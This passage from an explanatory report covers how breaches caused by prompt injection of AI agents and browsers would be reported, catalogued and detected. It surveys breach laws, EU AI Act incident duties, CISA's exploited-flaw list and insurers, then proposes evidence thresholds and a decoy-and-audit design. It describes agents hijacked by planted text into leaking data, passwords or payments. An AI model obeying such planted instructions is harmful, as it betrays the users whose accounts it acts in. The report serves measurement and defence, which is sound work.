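| US state breach laws | The organisation holding the data, to residents and often a state official | Varies; 30 days for residents in California | Generally no |
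| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | No. But the provider must look for a link between the system and the harm |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Not in the Act itself |

None of these laws requires a company to say publicly that a breach involved prompt injection. The accountant's firm could accurately report that someone had accessed files through an employee's account. Under EU guidance, the firm's internal record of the breach should cover the causes, but the public doesn't normally see that record. US securities rules let companies leave out technical details if disclosing them would hamper their response, and Massachusetts bars companies from describing the nature of the breach in their letters to residents.

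These duties also split the reporting of a large attack. If one malicious page hijacked agents at 500 small firms, each firm might send its own notice without knowing about the others. The browser maker could spot the pattern much more easily, but its reporting duties depend on its role in handling the data. When a private user's own files leak, it may be unclear whether anyone has to report it.

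The AI Act's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary AI browser falls into neither group, so many thefts through AI browsers would remain outside this duty even then.

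Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code under which they should provide a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to a harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Of all these requirements, this comes closest to covering prompt injection. But it applies only to serious incidents, and the reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

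### Flaw lists, databases and insurers

A CVE number, like the one EchoLeak received, identifies a known software flaw but doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds flaws to a shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, when there is "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2026). A directive described in CISA's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026) then requires federal civilian agencies to fix them by a deadline.

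Three of the agency's 2026 notices list no prompt-injection flaws. One entry's title could be mistaken for prompt injection because it describes Microsoft Word relying on "untrusted inputs" in a security decision, but the notice doesn't connect the flaw with a language model. Another entry concerns LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models, but thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* describes that flaw as SQL injection. The notices cover only a handful of the catalogue's more than 1,000 entries, so a prompt-injection flaw could be listed elsewhere in it.

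The catalogue is also badly suited to recording this kind of attack. A flaw needs a CVE number and a clear fix before CISA will list it, and vendors repair many AI services on their own servers, leaving customers with nothing to install. If CISA did list a prompt-injection flaw, that would be good evidence that criminals were using it, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had lost data, because CISA also counts attempted attacks as exploitation.

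AI incident databases are easier to search, but they rely heavily on news reports and can include demonstrations, such as Zenity's in the OECD database. The useful part of an entry is usually the original statement from the victim or vendor. Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic regularly describe accounts the companies have banned for misusing their models, but in indirect injection the account holder is the victim. The reports would have to count hijacked users separately to be much help.

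Insurers may learn the cause of a breach before the public, because they often pay for the investigation. But they tend to publish claims data by type of loss, such as ransomware or payment fraud. A payment made by a hijacked agent could easily be counted only as payment fraud unless the insurer also recorded how the thief arranged it.

### Signs to watch for

The thresholds below are proposals for the five levels of evidence. The exact numbers are debatable, but setting them in advance makes it harder to stretch the definition of a breach after a dramatic headline.

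| Level | Sign | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of concept | An independent team repeats an attack on a current product with default settings | At least 10 successes in 100 fresh attempts |
| 2. Planted instructions in public | Researchers find text that would send data or money to the same outsider | Ten unrelated websites, or 100 real mailboxes |
| 3. Obedience in the field | A vendor confirms from its logs that its product followed a stranger's harmful instruction | One real user outside any test |
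| 4. Confirmed harm | A victim loses something, and the victim or vendor attributes the loss to planted text | One case meets the definition; ten unrelated victims in a year would suggest a pattern |
| 5. Major public breach | The affected organisation, a regulator or a court finds that injection was a necessary step | Private records of 1,000 people, or losses of $1 million |

More successes at the first level should barely change estimates of real breaches, since researchers have already hijacked most of the well-known products. One well-documented case at the third level would be more informative, because nobody has publicly confirmed one for an AI browser.

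A campaign that hit several products would be stronger evidence still. If two vendors found the same attacker's address in their logs within a month, and each confirmed victims, that would show criminals had an attack that worked on more than one product. Vendors would need to state whether they were counting attempts, hijacked sessions or people who lost something. Even a precise number can be an upper limit, as Meta's probably was for the Instagram thefts.

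Researchers could look for breaches without waiting for victims. They could set up realistic decoy accounts, put a unique fake password in each mailbox and have agents browse ordinary websites while recording everything the agents read. If someone later used one of the passwords, the recording could help establish whether planted text had led the agent to give it away. Dragos used bait in a similar way, and in its worst case thieves made tens of thousands of service requests with stolen keys.

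### What would count against the prediction

A few years without reported breaches would be good evidence that no large ones had happened only if many people were using agents in their own accounts and somebody was checking for breaches. Use is growing, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports about 7 million users for the extension that replaced Atlas. That figure doesn't show how many of them let it act on sites where they are signed in.

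A reasonable test would run to the end of 2028. By then, at least 50 million people a month would need to use agents in logged-in accounts, and at least two large vendors would need to keep records of what their agents read and did. Outside auditors would check a random sample of those records. If they found no harmful hijackings, and no case had reached the fifth level, the prediction of major breaches would look much weaker.

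Auditors would need a large sample. If they find no hijackings in *n* randomly chosen sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding none in one million sessions would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to about three per million, or 150 hijackings a day if agents ran 50 million such sessions daily.

Auditors would also have to show that they can recognise a hijacking. To test this, the vendor could secretly add records of 1,000 staged hijackings to the sample. If the auditors found only 800, the upper limit would rise to about 3.75 per million, or nearly 190 a day. Real attacks may be harder to spot than staged ones, and a random sample could easily miss a brief campaign against one company. The audit would therefore need to run alongside investigations of actual losses, and the agent's records would have to be saved before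 anyone clears them.
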